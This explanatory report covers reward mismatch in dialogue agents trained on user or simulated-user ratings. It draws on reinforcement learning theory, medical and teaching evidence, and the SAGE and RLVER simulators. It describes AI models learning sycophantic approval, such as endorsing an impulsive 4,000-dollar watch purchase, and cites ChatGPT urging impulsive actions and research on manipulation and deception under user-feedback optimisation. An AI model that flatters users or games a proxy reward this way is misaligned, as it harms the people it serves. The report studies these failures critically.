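# Reward mismatch in dialogue agents trained on simulated user feedback

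## Training a dialogue agent on user feedback: the basic terms

A dialogue agent is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Most now run on a large language model, a network that developers first train to continue text and then adjust so that it answers questions and follows instructions. Developers often make this adjustment with reinforcement learning, in which the model's replies are rated and training makes the model more likely to produce replies like the highly rated ones. Developers can pay people for the ratings, collect them from users of a live product, or generate them with a second language model that simulates the user.

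A user's rating records how pleased that user was with a reply. For an agent that tracks lost parcels, that may be nearly all that matters. Counsellors, doctors, teachers and financial advisers must also meet a professional standard, which is what their profession expects of a competent practitioner, as set out in codes, guidelines and rating scales. The standard sometimes calls for a reply that the other person does not enjoy. A reward mismatch occurs when the reward, the number that training tries to raise, ranks replies differently than the professional standard does.

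### A client who wants permission to buy

To illustrate the difference, suppose a client writes to a counselling agent late one evening after a miserable week. A shop is selling a watch for 4,000 dollars, which would take most of the client's savings, and the offer ends at midnight. The client wants to hear that buying it is fine.

The agent could approve, telling the client that they have worked hard, deserve a treat and should go ahead. It could explore, acknowledging how bad the week has been and then asking what the client hopes the watch will change and how much they would want it without the deadline. Or it could give a scripted brush-off, saying that it doesn't discuss purchases and linking to a help page.

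The client may well give the approving reply the highest rating, since it grants the request at once. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists people's liking for validation and their short-sightedness among the reasons user feedback is imperfect. People rate a reply before its consequences arrive, so the client's rating would not reflect any later regret about the watch.

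A supervisor would prefer the exploring reply. In *Psychotherapy research for compulsive buying-shopping disorder*, Müller, Trotzke and colleagues (2025) describe cognitive behavioural therapy, the most researched treatment for the disorder, as teaching patients to identify and revise their automatic thoughts. They also propose exercises in which patients notice the urge to browse a shopping site and hold off until it fades. The client has mentioned only one watch, so this work supports asking about the urge but not diagnosing a disorder. Motivational interviewing, a counselling style that draws out the client's own reasons for change, also supports the exploring reply. Supervisors can check how closely a session follows that method with a fidelity scale, a scoring manual for trained raters, such as the *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1* (Moyers, Manuel and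 Ernst, 2014).

A real product has given replies similar to the approving one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists "urging impulsive actions" among the faults of a ChatGPT update that the company withdrew within days.

### States, replies and rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as the simplest case. The state is the room's temperature, the action is switching the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. For dialogue, *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) defines the state as the whole conversation so far and the action as the agent's next reply. The next state is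 the conversation with that reply and the user's answer added.

The policy is the dialogue model itself, treated as a rule π(a | s) that assigns a probability to each possible reply a in state s. Before training, the counselling agent might approve with probability 0.1, explore with 0.6 and brush the client off with 0.3. These three replies stand for kinds of reply; a real model spreads its probability over an enormous number of word sequences. The client's answers follow probabilities p(s′ | s, a), which depend on the agent's reply. The probability of a whole conversation is therefore the probability of its opening message, times the probability of each reply under the policy, times the probability of each client answer. Training can change only the reply probabilities. It looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over such conversations, often with later rewards discounted.

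In practice, most training on human feedback reduces this to a single step. As Lambert explains, developers draw a prompt from a dataset, the model writes one reply, the reply gets one reward, and the episode ends. The exploring reply therefore gets its reward before the client has answered its question.

### The training loop

OpenAI describes the training loop as follows. Developers give the model a prompt, rate each of its responses according to their reward signals, and update the model so that higher-rated responses become more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The updated model then writes the next batch of responses. OpenAI's signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answer. The weight given to each signal shapes the resulting behaviour.

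Left to itself the loop can pull a model far from the fluent, sensible text it started with, so developers usually subtract a penalty for drift. Writing r(x, y) for the reward of reply y to prompt x, the objective becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

Here π_ref is the model before this stage of training, and the KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of π_ref. A larger β keeps the policy closer to π_ref, even when moving further away would increase the reward.

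### Who rates, and what they rate

Paid annotators work from written guidelines, which give developers some control over what counts as good. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that instructions, cultural context and time pressure influence annotators' judgements, and that an annotator may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a paper from Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) object that annotators' priorities may differ from those of everyday users.

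Real users know what they wanted from the conversation, and their feedback is free for the provider. But it is sparse, usually a single tap, and occasionally malicious. Users also cannot see everything the agent does, and they seldom have the training to tell whether counselling is good or just pleasant. Simulated users are programs, now usually language models, that play the client and often give the rating too. They let a developer run thousands of conversations without exposing anyone to a half-trained agent, but they add a further guess about how people would react.

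A rating can cover one reply or the whole conversation, and the choice affects what training favours. Lang and colleagues point out that a chatbot short of information may do better by asking for details than by answering, but a rater cannot judge the question without seeing the conversation that follows. They therefore collect preferences between complete conversations. In their simulated lessons between a teacher and a student, agents trained this way outperformed agents trained one turn at a time. Comparing complete conversations would also favour the exploring reply if the client's answer to it was revealing.

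A single score for a long conversation does not show which turn produced it. *MICA* (2026), on emotional-support dialogue, addresses this by combining rewards for single turns with longer-run returns. *EIBench* (2026) adds a reward for each turn that leaves a simulated user less upset or more willing to engage, but evaluates only on the final outcome. Per-turn rewards give more detailed feedback, but they are risky in counselling because approving of the watch would probably cheer the client up immediately and so be rewarded.

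### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

People cannot score every reply that the loop produces, so developers train a reward model to predict their judgements. The reward model is typically a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Its training data are usually comparisons, each with a prompt, two replies and a label marking the preferred one. Lambert notes that the preferred reply need not be correct, only better than the other. If a client sees only the approving reply and the brush-off, and picks the approving one, the dataset gains a comparison that favours approval even though the client never saw the best reply.

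The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If replies i and j have scores r_i and r_j, the probability that a rater prefers i is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}, \qquad \text{with the gap } d = r_i - r_j.$$

The fraction is the logistic function of the gap d, written σ(d). It is one half when the two scores are equal and approaches 1 as i's score rises relative to the other.

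Suppose the approving reply scores 2, the exploring reply 1 and the brush-off −1. The model then predicts that a client prefers the approving reply to the exploring one with probability σ(1), about 0.73, and the exploring reply to the brush-off with probability σ(2), about 0.88.

Fitting works in reverse, estimating unknown scores from known choices. For each comparison, the training procedure reduces the loss −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). With the scores above, a client contributes a loss of 0.31 if they chose approval over exploration and 1.31 if they chose exploration. Reducing the larger loss moves the two scores closer together. If 73 clients in 100 prefer approval, the total loss is lowest when the gap between the scores is ln(73/27), or almost exactly 1.

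Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 2 means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, therefore recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons not used in training, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to. The 27 clients who wanted exploration affect the reward model only by somewhat narrowing the gap between the scores for approval and exploration. A policy trained to produce higher-scoring replies will favour approval for these clients too, unless something in their messages distinguishes them from the others.

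### Learning from a thumb

Users of a live product rarely compare two replies. They press a thumb or a heart under one reply, or more often press nothing. The Bradley-Terry loss needs scores for two replies to the same prompt, so it cannot use a label on a single reply. A developer also cannot simply pair one user's thumbs-up with another's thumbs-down, because the two users wrote different prompts.

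One remedy is to train a classifier to predict the reaction. Han and colleagues trained theirs on a million replies from Meta's chatbot, each labelled 1 if the user had added a heart and 0 if not. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive a heart, so they raised the share of positive examples in the training data to 10%. The predicted probability of a heart serves as the reward. Replies that satisfied users but got no heart are labelled 0, so the signal is narrower than satisfaction. Hearts are also more common in certain kinds of conversation, and people often use them to end a chat warmly.

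The other remedy does without a separate reward model. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, start from the quantity

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

which measures how much likelier a reply has become since training began. They compare it with a reference point z₀, an estimate of the policy's general drift. A reply with a thumbs-up contributes λ_D σ(β(r_θ − z₀)) to the value that training maximises, and a reply with a thumbs-down contributes λ_U σ(β(z₀ − r_θ)), where the two λ's weight good and bad examples. An approved reply thus has to gain more than the policy has drifted overall, which discourages blunt changes. In tests on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters the method matched or beat a leading pairwise method, even though it saw only single labels. With one 7-billion-parameter model it still did so after the researchers had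 thrown away up to 90% of the approved examples.

Williams and colleagues use this method in rounds. In each round, they collect conversations with the latest policy, add thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, and update the policy. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes a closely related method, Binary Classifier Optimization, which trains the policy itself as a classifier of approved and rejected replies.

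### Proxy reward and reward mismatch

Whichever route the feedback takes, the policy is trained on a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. This reward can fail in two ways. The reward model may predict clients' ratings badly, which more or better data will help fix. Or it may predict them well, but the clients' ranking differs from the professional standard. This second failure is the reward mismatch, and training on more ratings from the same clients only makes the reward model reproduce it more exactly.

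*Substance over Style* (Srinivas, Xu and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence on whether clients' rankings depart from the standard. In the study, 31 people held 155 conversations with five health-coaching agents. Professional coaches had told the researchers that understanding a client's goals and motivations is a core skill. Yet with the other ratings held constant, users were less satisfied the more they felt that an agent had helped them explore the motivation behind their goal. The researchers attribute this partly to one agent that kept asking questions, which only 3% of users ranked in their top two. For 68% of users, the first choice was an agent that asked some questions and then made a recommendation. Clients may therefore accept exploration when it leads to a recommendation, and Williams and colleagues themselves expect many real users in therapy-like conversations to reward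 difficult truths over validation.

Still, if the ratings do favour approval, the counselling agent will give more approving replies, and how many more depends on β, the weight of the drift penalty. The policy that maximises reward minus this penalty gives each reply a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · e^{r(x, y)/β}. Approval, exploration and the brush-off start with probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and score 2, 1 and −1. With β = 1, approval rises to 30%, exploration rises to 66%, and the brush-off falls to 4%. A supervisor might be content with this, since only the worst reply became less likely. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.25, approval rises to 90% and exploration falls to 10%. This is a small example of over-optimisation, where a higher proxy reward comes with worse results on the real aim. If the top two scores were swapped, as the supervisor would prefer, the same weak penalty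 would put more than 99% on exploration.

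## How client satisfaction and professional standards come apart in human practice

Clients and supervisors can disagree about a human counsellor's work, just as they might about the agent's reply on the watch. Most measurements of this disagreement come from medicine and teaching, where patients and students routinely rate their clinicians and teachers, and health records or later grades provide a second measure.

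### What a professional standard contains

Professional standards include duties that clients may resent. The American Counseling Association's code of ethics (2014) requires counsellors to protect what clients confide, except where disclosure would prevent serious and foreseeable harm. A client may be furious with a counsellor who applies that exception correctly. Doctors, too, must raise subjects that patients may not welcome. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) lists substance abuse, psychiatric illness, failure to follow treatment and the risks of tests that the patient has asked for but may not need.

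Other parts of a standard describe a method, such as motivational interviewing. Fidelity to this method is scored with the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code. A rater listens to part of a session, usually 20 minutes, and gives four overall scores from 1 to 5 for how well the counsellor draws out the client's own talk of change, avoids encouraging talk against it, works as a partner and shows empathy. The rater also counts particular behaviours, such as questions, attempts to persuade, and reflections, in which the counsellor restates what the client has said. The manual suggests at least two reflections per question for good practice, though its thresholds rest on expert opinion. If the client with the watch had come for help with spending, the approving reply would score badly on this scale, as would a lecture on debt, which counts as persuasion unless the client has agreed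 to hear it.

The Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which Young and Beck developed in 1980, does the same for cognitive therapy. Raters score eleven items from 0 to 6, including whether the therapist sets an agenda, helps the patient reach conclusions through questions, and assigns and reviews homework. Trials often use a total of 40 out of 66 as the threshold for competence.

Neither scale measures whether the client liked the session or got better. In a meta-analysis of 36 studies, Webb, DeRubeis and Barber (2010) found that patients' outcomes correlated only 0.02 with therapists' adherence to the method and 0.07 with their competence in it, and neither correlation differed reliably from zero. One possible reason is that researchers select and supervise the therapists in trials, so scores vary little. Therapists may also follow the manual more closely when a patient is doing badly. Even so,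 a high fidelity score is evidence that the therapist used the method but only weak evidence that the patient benefited, which matters if such a scale is to be used as a reward.

Professional standards also include goals that take time to achieve. A patient with a phobia may do an exercise that raises anxiety this week to lower it by next month. A calculus course should prepare students for the engineering courses that follow. A rating at the end of a session comes too early to reflect either result.

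### Refusing an antibiotic

Most colds and cases of bronchitis come from viruses, which antibiotics do not treat, so the professional standard is unusually clear. Kambam, Salehian and colleagues (2024), in *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice*, studied adults' video appointments for these illnesses with a US practice. They excluded visits with another diagnosis that might justify an antibiotic. Patients rated 47,695 of the remaining 68,607 visits from one to five stars immediately after the call.

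Ratings varied little, since patients gave five stars to over 95% of visits. Still, the share was 97.7% for visits that ended with an antibiotic, 95.6% for those that ended with another prescription, such as a nasal spray, and 92.4% for those that ended with no prescription. After adjustment for diagnosis, visit length, and patient and clinician characteristics, the odds of five stars were 2.56 times as high with an antibiotic as with no prescription.

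Kambam and colleagues question whether differences of a few percentage points are meaningful, but the relative difference in one-star ratings is large. Patients gave one star to 2.4% of visits without a prescription and to 0.14% of visits with an antibiotic, a ratio of about 17. This comparison is unadjusted, and patients who received antibiotics were much more likely to have a bronchitis diagnosis. Still, a clinician who wanted to avoid one-star ratings would have an incentive to prescribe antibiotics unnecessarily.

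The practice had also trained its clinicians, partly through role play, to explain why an antibiotic would not help. They prescribed antibiotics almost 75% less often for upper respiratory infections than published telehealth rates suggest, and about half as often for bronchitis, yet their ratings were higher than those in earlier studies. In one of those studies, summarised by NEJM Journal Watch, 66% of 8,437 telemedicine visits for respiratory infections ended with an antibiotic prescription. Other differences between the practices may explain part of the contrast, but clinicians can evidently prescribe few antibiotics and still get good ratings. CIDRAP's *Telemedicine study raises stewardship concerns* (2019) describes a similar pattern in children's care. Paediatricians were less likely than other doctors to prescribe antibiotics, yet had 1.5 times the odds of a five-star rating. Longer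 visits were associated with better ratings only when the doctor prescribed no antibiotic, which fits the idea that explaining a refusal takes time.

Satisfaction also depends on what the patient came for. *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?* studied outpatients with acute cough in several countries and found that 95% were satisfied. Only those who had hoped for antibiotics were less satisfied when they got none. Clinicians' guesses about which patients were satisfied matched the patients' own answers barely more often than chance.

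Trials differ on whether limiting antibiotics lowers patient satisfaction. *Systematic review of patient-oriented interventions to reduce unnecessary use of antibiotics* includes trials that compared an immediate prescription with a delayed one, which patients use only if they fail to improve. In one trial, 77% were satisfied with the delayed prescription and 91% with the immediate one; in another, the figures were 96% and 94%. *Reduction of antibiotic prescriptions for acute respiratory tract infections in primary care* reports a trial of an intervention to reduce prescribing in which 76% of patients were at least very satisfied, compared with 63% in the control group. Patients' ratings seem to depend a good deal on how the doctor handles a refusal.

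### Satisfaction, cost and mortality

Fenton and colleagues looked for consequences of patient satisfaction across all medical care, using a nationally representative US survey that followed 51,946 adults for two years each. Patients said how often their doctors had listened carefully, explained things clearly, shown respect and spent enough time with them, and rated their health care from 0 to 10. The researchers combined the five answers, divided patients into four equal groups by satisfaction in the first year, and compared the groups' care in the second. They adjusted for factors including income, insurance, illness, self-rated health and earlier use of care.

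The most satisfied quarter of patients spent 8.8% more on health care in total and 9.1% more on prescription drugs than the least satisfied quarter. Their odds of a hospital admission were 12% higher, though they were somewhat less likely to visit an emergency department. The researchers also had death records for 36,428 of the patients, covering an average of 3.9 years. In this group, the most satisfied quarter had a 26% higher risk of death than the least satisfied (95% confidence interval 5% to 53%).

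Fenton and colleagues suggest that satisfied patients may receive more discretionary care, meaning tests and treatments with little or no medical benefit, and that some of this care harms them. They could not test that explanation directly, because they had no record of which care was unnecessary. Alternatively, seriously ill people may rely more on their doctors and feel more grateful to them. But the most satisfied patients reported better health on average, and their excess risk of death rose to 44% when the researchers excluded everyone with poor self-rated health or at least three chronic diseases. The study was observational, however, so illness that the survey missed could still account for some of the difference. The risk also did not rise steadily with satisfaction. Patients in the two middle quarters had risks only 8% and 2% above those in the lowest, and neither difference was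 statistically significant.

Other studies link higher satisfaction to better outcomes. *Elements of patient satisfaction*, a review, cites evidence that patients who were happier with their hospital care and discharge planning were less likely to return within 30 days. According to *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings*, Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, spent 2,698 dollars less per major operation at hospitals with higher satisfaction scores. *Patient-Reported Outcomes and Total Health Care Expenditure in Prediction of Patient Satisfaction* analysed a later round of the survey that Fenton and colleagues had used, and found that satisfied patients both spent more and reported better health. Together, these results give no reason to think that pleasing patients generally raises their risk of death, but they do show that a satisfaction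 score is a poor substitute for a measure of health.

### Feeling taught and being taught

Education allows cleaner experiments, because researchers can teach the same student in two ways and test the result. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) reports such an experiment with 149 students in introductory physics courses at Harvard. The researchers randomly split the students into two groups for two consecutive classes. In the first class, on static equilibrium, one group heard a polished lecture while the other tried the same problems in small groups before the instructor gave the solutions. The groups swapped methods for the second class, on fluids. Both methods used identical handouts, slides and solutions. After each class, students rated how much they felt they had learned, then took a twelve-question test written by someone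 who had not seen the teaching materials.

Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test after the active class than after the lecture, but their feeling of learning was 0.56 standard deviations lower. They also rated the instructor as more effective after the lecture and were more inclined to want all their physics courses taught as lectures. In follow-up interviews, 15 of 17 students called the active classes disjointed compared with the lectures, and 14 described frustration and confusion. Deslauriers and colleagues argue that students took the effort of solving hard problems as a sign that they were learning badly. Students who already knew more physics judged their own learning somewhat more accurately.

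Active teaching does not always make students feel they are learning less. Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues ran a similar crossover trial with 146 second-year medical students, using an adapted version of the same survey (*Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, 2024). Active classes raised test scores by 0.27 standard deviations and the feeling of learning by 0.56, the same amount by which that feeling fell at Harvard. These students had already experienced team-based learning in their first year, and they spent only a minute or two discussing each question before the instructor explained the answer. Either difference may have made the method feel less like failure, though the trial did not test their effects.

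Students' views of active learning can also improve. Deslauriers told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that overall evaluations had risen in every Harvard course his group had converted to it. In one later course, the instructor spent 20 minutes near the start explaining why effort can feel like poor learning. By the end of the semester, over 65% of students said their view of active learning had improved, but there was no comparison group without the talk.

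A test at the end of class can come too soon to show how teaching affects students' later work. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) used records from the US Air Force Academy, where students are randomly assigned to professors in required courses, so popular professors could not attract better students. Everyone in introductory calculus followed the same syllabus and sat the same exams, which the professors marked jointly. Students then had to take further mathematics and engineering courses, regardless of how they had done in calculus. Carrell and West could therefore separately estimate each calculus professor's effect on students' results in calculus and in the later courses.

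Carrell and West found that professors with higher student ratings tended to raise results in calculus (rank correlation 0.36) and lower them in later courses (−0.31). The professor who did least for students' later results ranked sixth on student ratings and seventh on calculus results. So judging professors by exam grades, an objective score, would be misleading in the same direction as judging them by ratings. Carrell and West speculate that less experienced professors stuck to the material on the exam, while more experienced ones gave a broader understanding that helped students later.

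The size of this conflict is uncertain. A professor one standard deviation better than average raised students' results by only about 0.05 standard deviations, in calculus or afterwards. The rank correlation between professors' estimated effects on calculus results and on later results was −0.68, but the model's variances and covariance imply a correlation of only about −0.15, and the covariance was not statistically significant. The evidence that ratings reward the wrong professors is stronger than the evidence that good calculus results come at the expense of later learning.

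### What clients judge well

Psychotherapy offers the best evidence that clients' judgements deserve attention. Researchers often ask clients to rate the therapeutic alliance, which is how far client and therapist agree on the goals and tasks of the therapy and trust each other. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) combined 295 studies with more than 30,000 patients and found a correlation of 0.28 between alliance and outcome. Alliance therefore accounts for roughly 8% of the variation in outcomes, and early improvement may strengthen the alliance as well as result from it. But the correlation is well above those that Webb and colleagues found between outcome and expert ratings of adherence and competence.

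Therapeutic alliance, which includes agreement on goals, differs from client satisfaction. A client can be pleased by a counsellor's approval without having agreed on anything to work on. Alliance questionnaires cover matters the client is well placed to know, such as whether client and counsellor are working towards the same goal. Patients' reports of their experience can also be informative in medicine. Doyle, Lennox and Bell (2013) reviewed 55 studies and found that better patient experience generally went with safer and more effective care, including better adherence to treatment. A patient who feels able to speak up may report a symptom that the doctor would otherwise miss.

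Clients' ratings are most useful for what clients can observe. A patient knows whether the doctor listened, but usually cannot tell whether a cough needs an antibiotic. Similarly, a student leaving a lecture cannot know how much of it will help in next year's engineering course. An overall rating combines these judgements. If that rating is a dialogue agent's only reward, training cannot distinguish a reply that earned the user's trust from an equally rated one that granted a request the agent should have refused.

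### Goods internal to a practice

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gives a reason for practitioners to care about more than the rating. He describes a practice as a complex cooperative activity, such as chess, medicine or architecture, that has its own standards of excellence. His example is a child who doesn't want to play chess but agrees to play for sweets, with extra sweets for winning. While the sweets are the only reason to play, the child has every reason to cheat if cheating works. MacIntyre hopes that the child will come to value what chess itself offers, including analytical skill and strategic imagination, which cheating cannot provide.

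MacIntyre calls the skill and imagination involved in chess internal goods, because people can obtain them only by playing chess or a very similar game. Sweets, money and status are external goods, which people can gain in many other ways. A five-star rating is also external, since a doctor can earn the same rating by explaining carefully or by prescribing a needless antibiotic. Institutions such as hospitals have to pursue external goods to survive, and MacIntyre thinks this always puts some pressure on the practices they support. Fenton and colleagues note that some US health plans use satisfaction surveys to set doctors' incentive pay.

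The distinction between internal and external goods is less clear in counselling than in chess. Counselling is partly meant to help clients live better by their own standards, so their experience is at least partly internal to the practice. MacIntyre also holds that people without experience of a practice are poor judges of its internal goods. That is plausible for the technical side of medicine or the design of a calculus course, but clients take part in counselling, and the alliance research suggests that they notice things expert raters miss.

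In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) apply a related idea to AI, arguing that a system should meet the normative standards that suit its social role rather than aim to satisfy people's preferences. A system with a narrow task needs standards for that task, while a general assistant should aim at the ideal of a good assistant. Preferences are a poor target because they change over time, depend on context and may themselves result from a harmful environment. For example, satisfying an addicted person's wish for the next dose may go against what that person values.

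Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' argument bears on what developers should ask raters to judge. They say that when paid annotators choose which of two replies is more truthful or less harmful, the annotators are judging how well each reply meets a criterion, rather than really expressing their own preferences as users. A model can learn the criterion from those judgements. A client's thumbs-up shows whether the client liked the reply, which is different from whether it was good counselling. Either can be recorded as a number between 0 and 1, but a reward model trained on whether clients liked replies will learn to predict what clients like.

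Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise learned rewards but consider them reasonable in narrow settings where people can readily trade one value against another, such as buying groceries or planning a trip. Counselling is a poor fit because a client may be unable to decide whether relief tonight matters more than being solvent next month, and helping with that difficulty is part of the counsellor's job.

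### When the profession is wrong

Training an agent to follow professional standards is also risky, because professions make mistakes and sometimes impose their values on the people they serve. The American Psychiatric Association classed homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973. A counselling agent trained to match expert judgement in 1970 would have learned to treat gay clients as ill, and those clients' low ratings would have been a better guide. Professionals can also fall short of a sound standard, as they did when doctors prescribed antibiotics in two thirds of telemedicine visits for infections that are usually viral. An agent trained to copy those doctors would learn to prescribe the same way.

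Professional standards can change, and clients can help change them. Gay activists protested at psychiatrists' meetings from 1970 and, together with research that contradicted the diagnosis, helped get homosexuality removed from the list of mental disorders. MacIntyre likewise allows that a practice's standards have a history and remain open to criticism, although a beginner has to start by accepting them. Persistent client dissatisfaction is therefore a reason to re-examine a standard, but a low rating alone is not a reason to abandon it, since a patient refused an antibiotic for a cold would also give a low rating.

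Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and want all the relevant stakeholders, not just professionals, to negotiate and agree on the standards. For judgements about harm, they suggest giving priority to the people a system is most likely to hurt, who often know more about its effects. In cases of serious disagreement, they suggest perhaps giving full weight to whoever objects most strongly. They offer these as options to consider, and an agreement between counsellors, clients and developers would still have to settle who counts as affected and what happens when the parties cannot agree.

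A good standard can itself forbid paternalism. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a good assistant as one that helps people make informed choices and doesn't pretend to know which option is best when the options are hard to compare. Similarly, under the motivational interviewing code, counsellors score higher for emphasising the client's autonomy and lower for confronting or pushing the client. Under either standard, the agent may question the client about the watch but has no authority to stop the purchase.

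## How a simulated user turns a conversation into a reward

The designer of a simulated user must decide who the user is, what that person wants, how they answer each reply, and how to turn their reaction into a number. If a program played the client with the watch, those decisions would largely determine whether approval or exploration earned more reward.

### From booking a table to improving a mood

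Reinforcement learning needs many conversations, and holding them with people is expensive. *Towards End-to-End Reinforcement Learning of Dialogue Agents for Information Access* (Dhingra, Li and colleagues, 2016) gives this as the reason for using a simulator. The agent helped users find an entry in a database, such as a film, and its aim was to return the right entry in as few turns as possible.

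*How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (Shi, Qian and colleagues, 2019) compared six simulators for a restaurant-booking task. Each simulated user started with a goal, such as finding a moderately priced Italian restaurant on the east side of town, booking a table for five at 12:15 on Monday and getting the reference number. Three simulators chose their next move by hand-written rules. After a recommendation, for instance, the user might ask for another option or go on to book. The other three learned their moves from recorded dialogues. The agent received +1 for completing the task or −1 for failing, and lost 0.1 for each additional turn.

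A program can check whether the agent booked the right table, so this reward does not depend on whether the user liked the agent. The simulator still influenced what the agent learned, because two thirds of the available goals involved asking for information and only one third involved a reservation. This pushed the agent towards giving information, so Shi and colleagues added reservation goals to even out the numbers.

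Language models let developers simulate people whose aims are harder to check than booking a table, such as people seeking counselling, because a developer can describe a person in a prompt instead of writing rules for every move. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) surveys this work and orders the simulators from cooperative users with a task to vague, emotional users with lasting personalities. Rewards have changed along with the users, from a single signal of task success to dedicated reward models for qualities such as empathy.

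### Inside a simulated user

*Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes SAGE, a system from Tencent for testing how well dialogue agents give emotional support. A language model plays the user from a description with four parts: a persona, the background to the conversation, a goal, and an intention that the user pursues without revealing it. A model writes the persona from an age, three personality keywords and three sentences the person might say to friends. The background covers what has happened, who is in conflict and what the user has already tried.

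SAGE defines eight hidden intentions for simulated users who seek emotional support. Four call for thought or practical help: a critical analysis of the problem, guidance in self-reflection, an explanation of other people's behaviour, or advice that works. The other four call for a response to the user's feelings: attentive listening, deep empathy, sincere praise, or agreement that the user is not at fault.

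After each reply from the agent, the simulator first updates an emotion score between 0 and 100. The prompt has the model work out what the agent meant, whether the reply fits the user's goal and hidden intention, and what the user now thinks and feels. The model then gives a change between −10 and +10. A second prompt uses these thoughts and the new score to write the user's next message. At 100 the user says thank you and goodbye, and at a very low score the user walks out. Leaving aside the limits of the scale, the score after T replies is

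$$e_T = e_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_t, \qquad -10 \le \Delta_t \le 10,$$

where e₀ is the starting score and Δ_t the change after reply t.

The final score is therefore a total of immediate reactions. The simulator never rescores an early question that irritated the user, even if it proved useful later. The agent can make up the lost points only through later replies that raise the score. By contrast, Lang and colleagues collected comparisons of complete conversations, in which a rater can credit an early question for what it led to. Williams and colleagues also have a language model judge the user's reaction, but ask it for a rating from 1 to 10.

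The designer's idea of a good reply influences the reward before the conversation starts. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which uses SAGE for training, publishes the prompts. The prompt for generating a simulated user's background also tells the model to write rules for which replies will suit the user's hidden intention and raise their emotion, and which will lower it. These rules become part of the scoring prompt. The designer has already chosen the list of intentions and told the model that the user should put the hidden intention first, "rather than seeking specific advice". The designer also instructs every user to satisfy their "emotional value" by talking.

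Suppose the client with the watch starts at 50 and has the hidden intention of hearing that they have done nothing wrong. Under the resulting rules, approval might add 8 points and exploration might subtract 5. If the designer had drawn the self-reflection intention instead, the effects might have been reversed. The agent never sees the intention and has to infer it from the client's messages. A supervisor would prefer the exploring reply in both cases, so the reward matches the professional standard only when the rules drawn from the hidden intention happen to reward exploration.

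### Training on the final emotion score

Wang and colleagues turned this test into a training environment. The reward for a whole conversation is the final emotion score divided by 100:

$$r = \frac{e_T}{100}.$$

The training set had 500 scenarios and the test set had another 100, all built on the same eight hidden intentions. Half of the training scenarios called for thought or practical help, and the other half for a response to feelings. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model with no special training in emotional support. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, played the users.

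Each training conversation begins with a scenario. The policy replies, the simulator updates the score and answers, and the exchange continues until the user is satisfied, the score falls to zero or the conversation reaches its limit. This limit is ten turns in the paper but eight in its appendix. The researchers compared two training algorithms. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) limits how much each update can change the policy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples a group of four conversations and favours those that score above the group's average. The researchers ran each algorithm with and without an instruction for the policy to write private reasoning before every reply.

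The untrained model scored 13.3 on the Sentient Benchmark, the average final emotion score across 100 test scenarios. PPO with reasoning raised this to 79.2, close to the 82.4 scored by Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a leading model. The share of conversations in which the user reached full satisfaction rose from 2% to 42%, and the share ending below 10 points fell from 76% to 9%. PPO without reasoning reached 61.7, and GRPO reached 68.3 without reasoning and 72.0 with it. The best policy also improved from 37.8 to 62.1 in simulated everyday chit-chat, which it had not been trained on. Its scores on tests of mathematics, coding and instruction-following changed by less than two points.

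Training also shifted the policy from offering solutions towards showing empathy. On a scale from −5 for solutions to +5 for empathy, the policy moved from strongly negative to about +4. Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 label the strategies in each reply. Praise became more common, and empathy that went beyond stock sympathy became about eight times as frequent in the best policy. Advice and analysis of the problem stayed rare, even though half of the simulated users wanted some kind of thought or practical help. When the best policy did give advice, the user's score rose afterwards, whereas early in training it had fallen by about 4 points on average.

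The researchers take this as evidence that the policy learned when advice was welcome instead of using it as a shortcut. A supervisor trained in motivational interviewing might partly agree, since that method also discourages pushing advice on clients. But the supervisor would want to know whether the advice was sound, and the scoring prompt has the model consider only whether the advice suited what the user wanted.

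### Reproducible scores and valid scores

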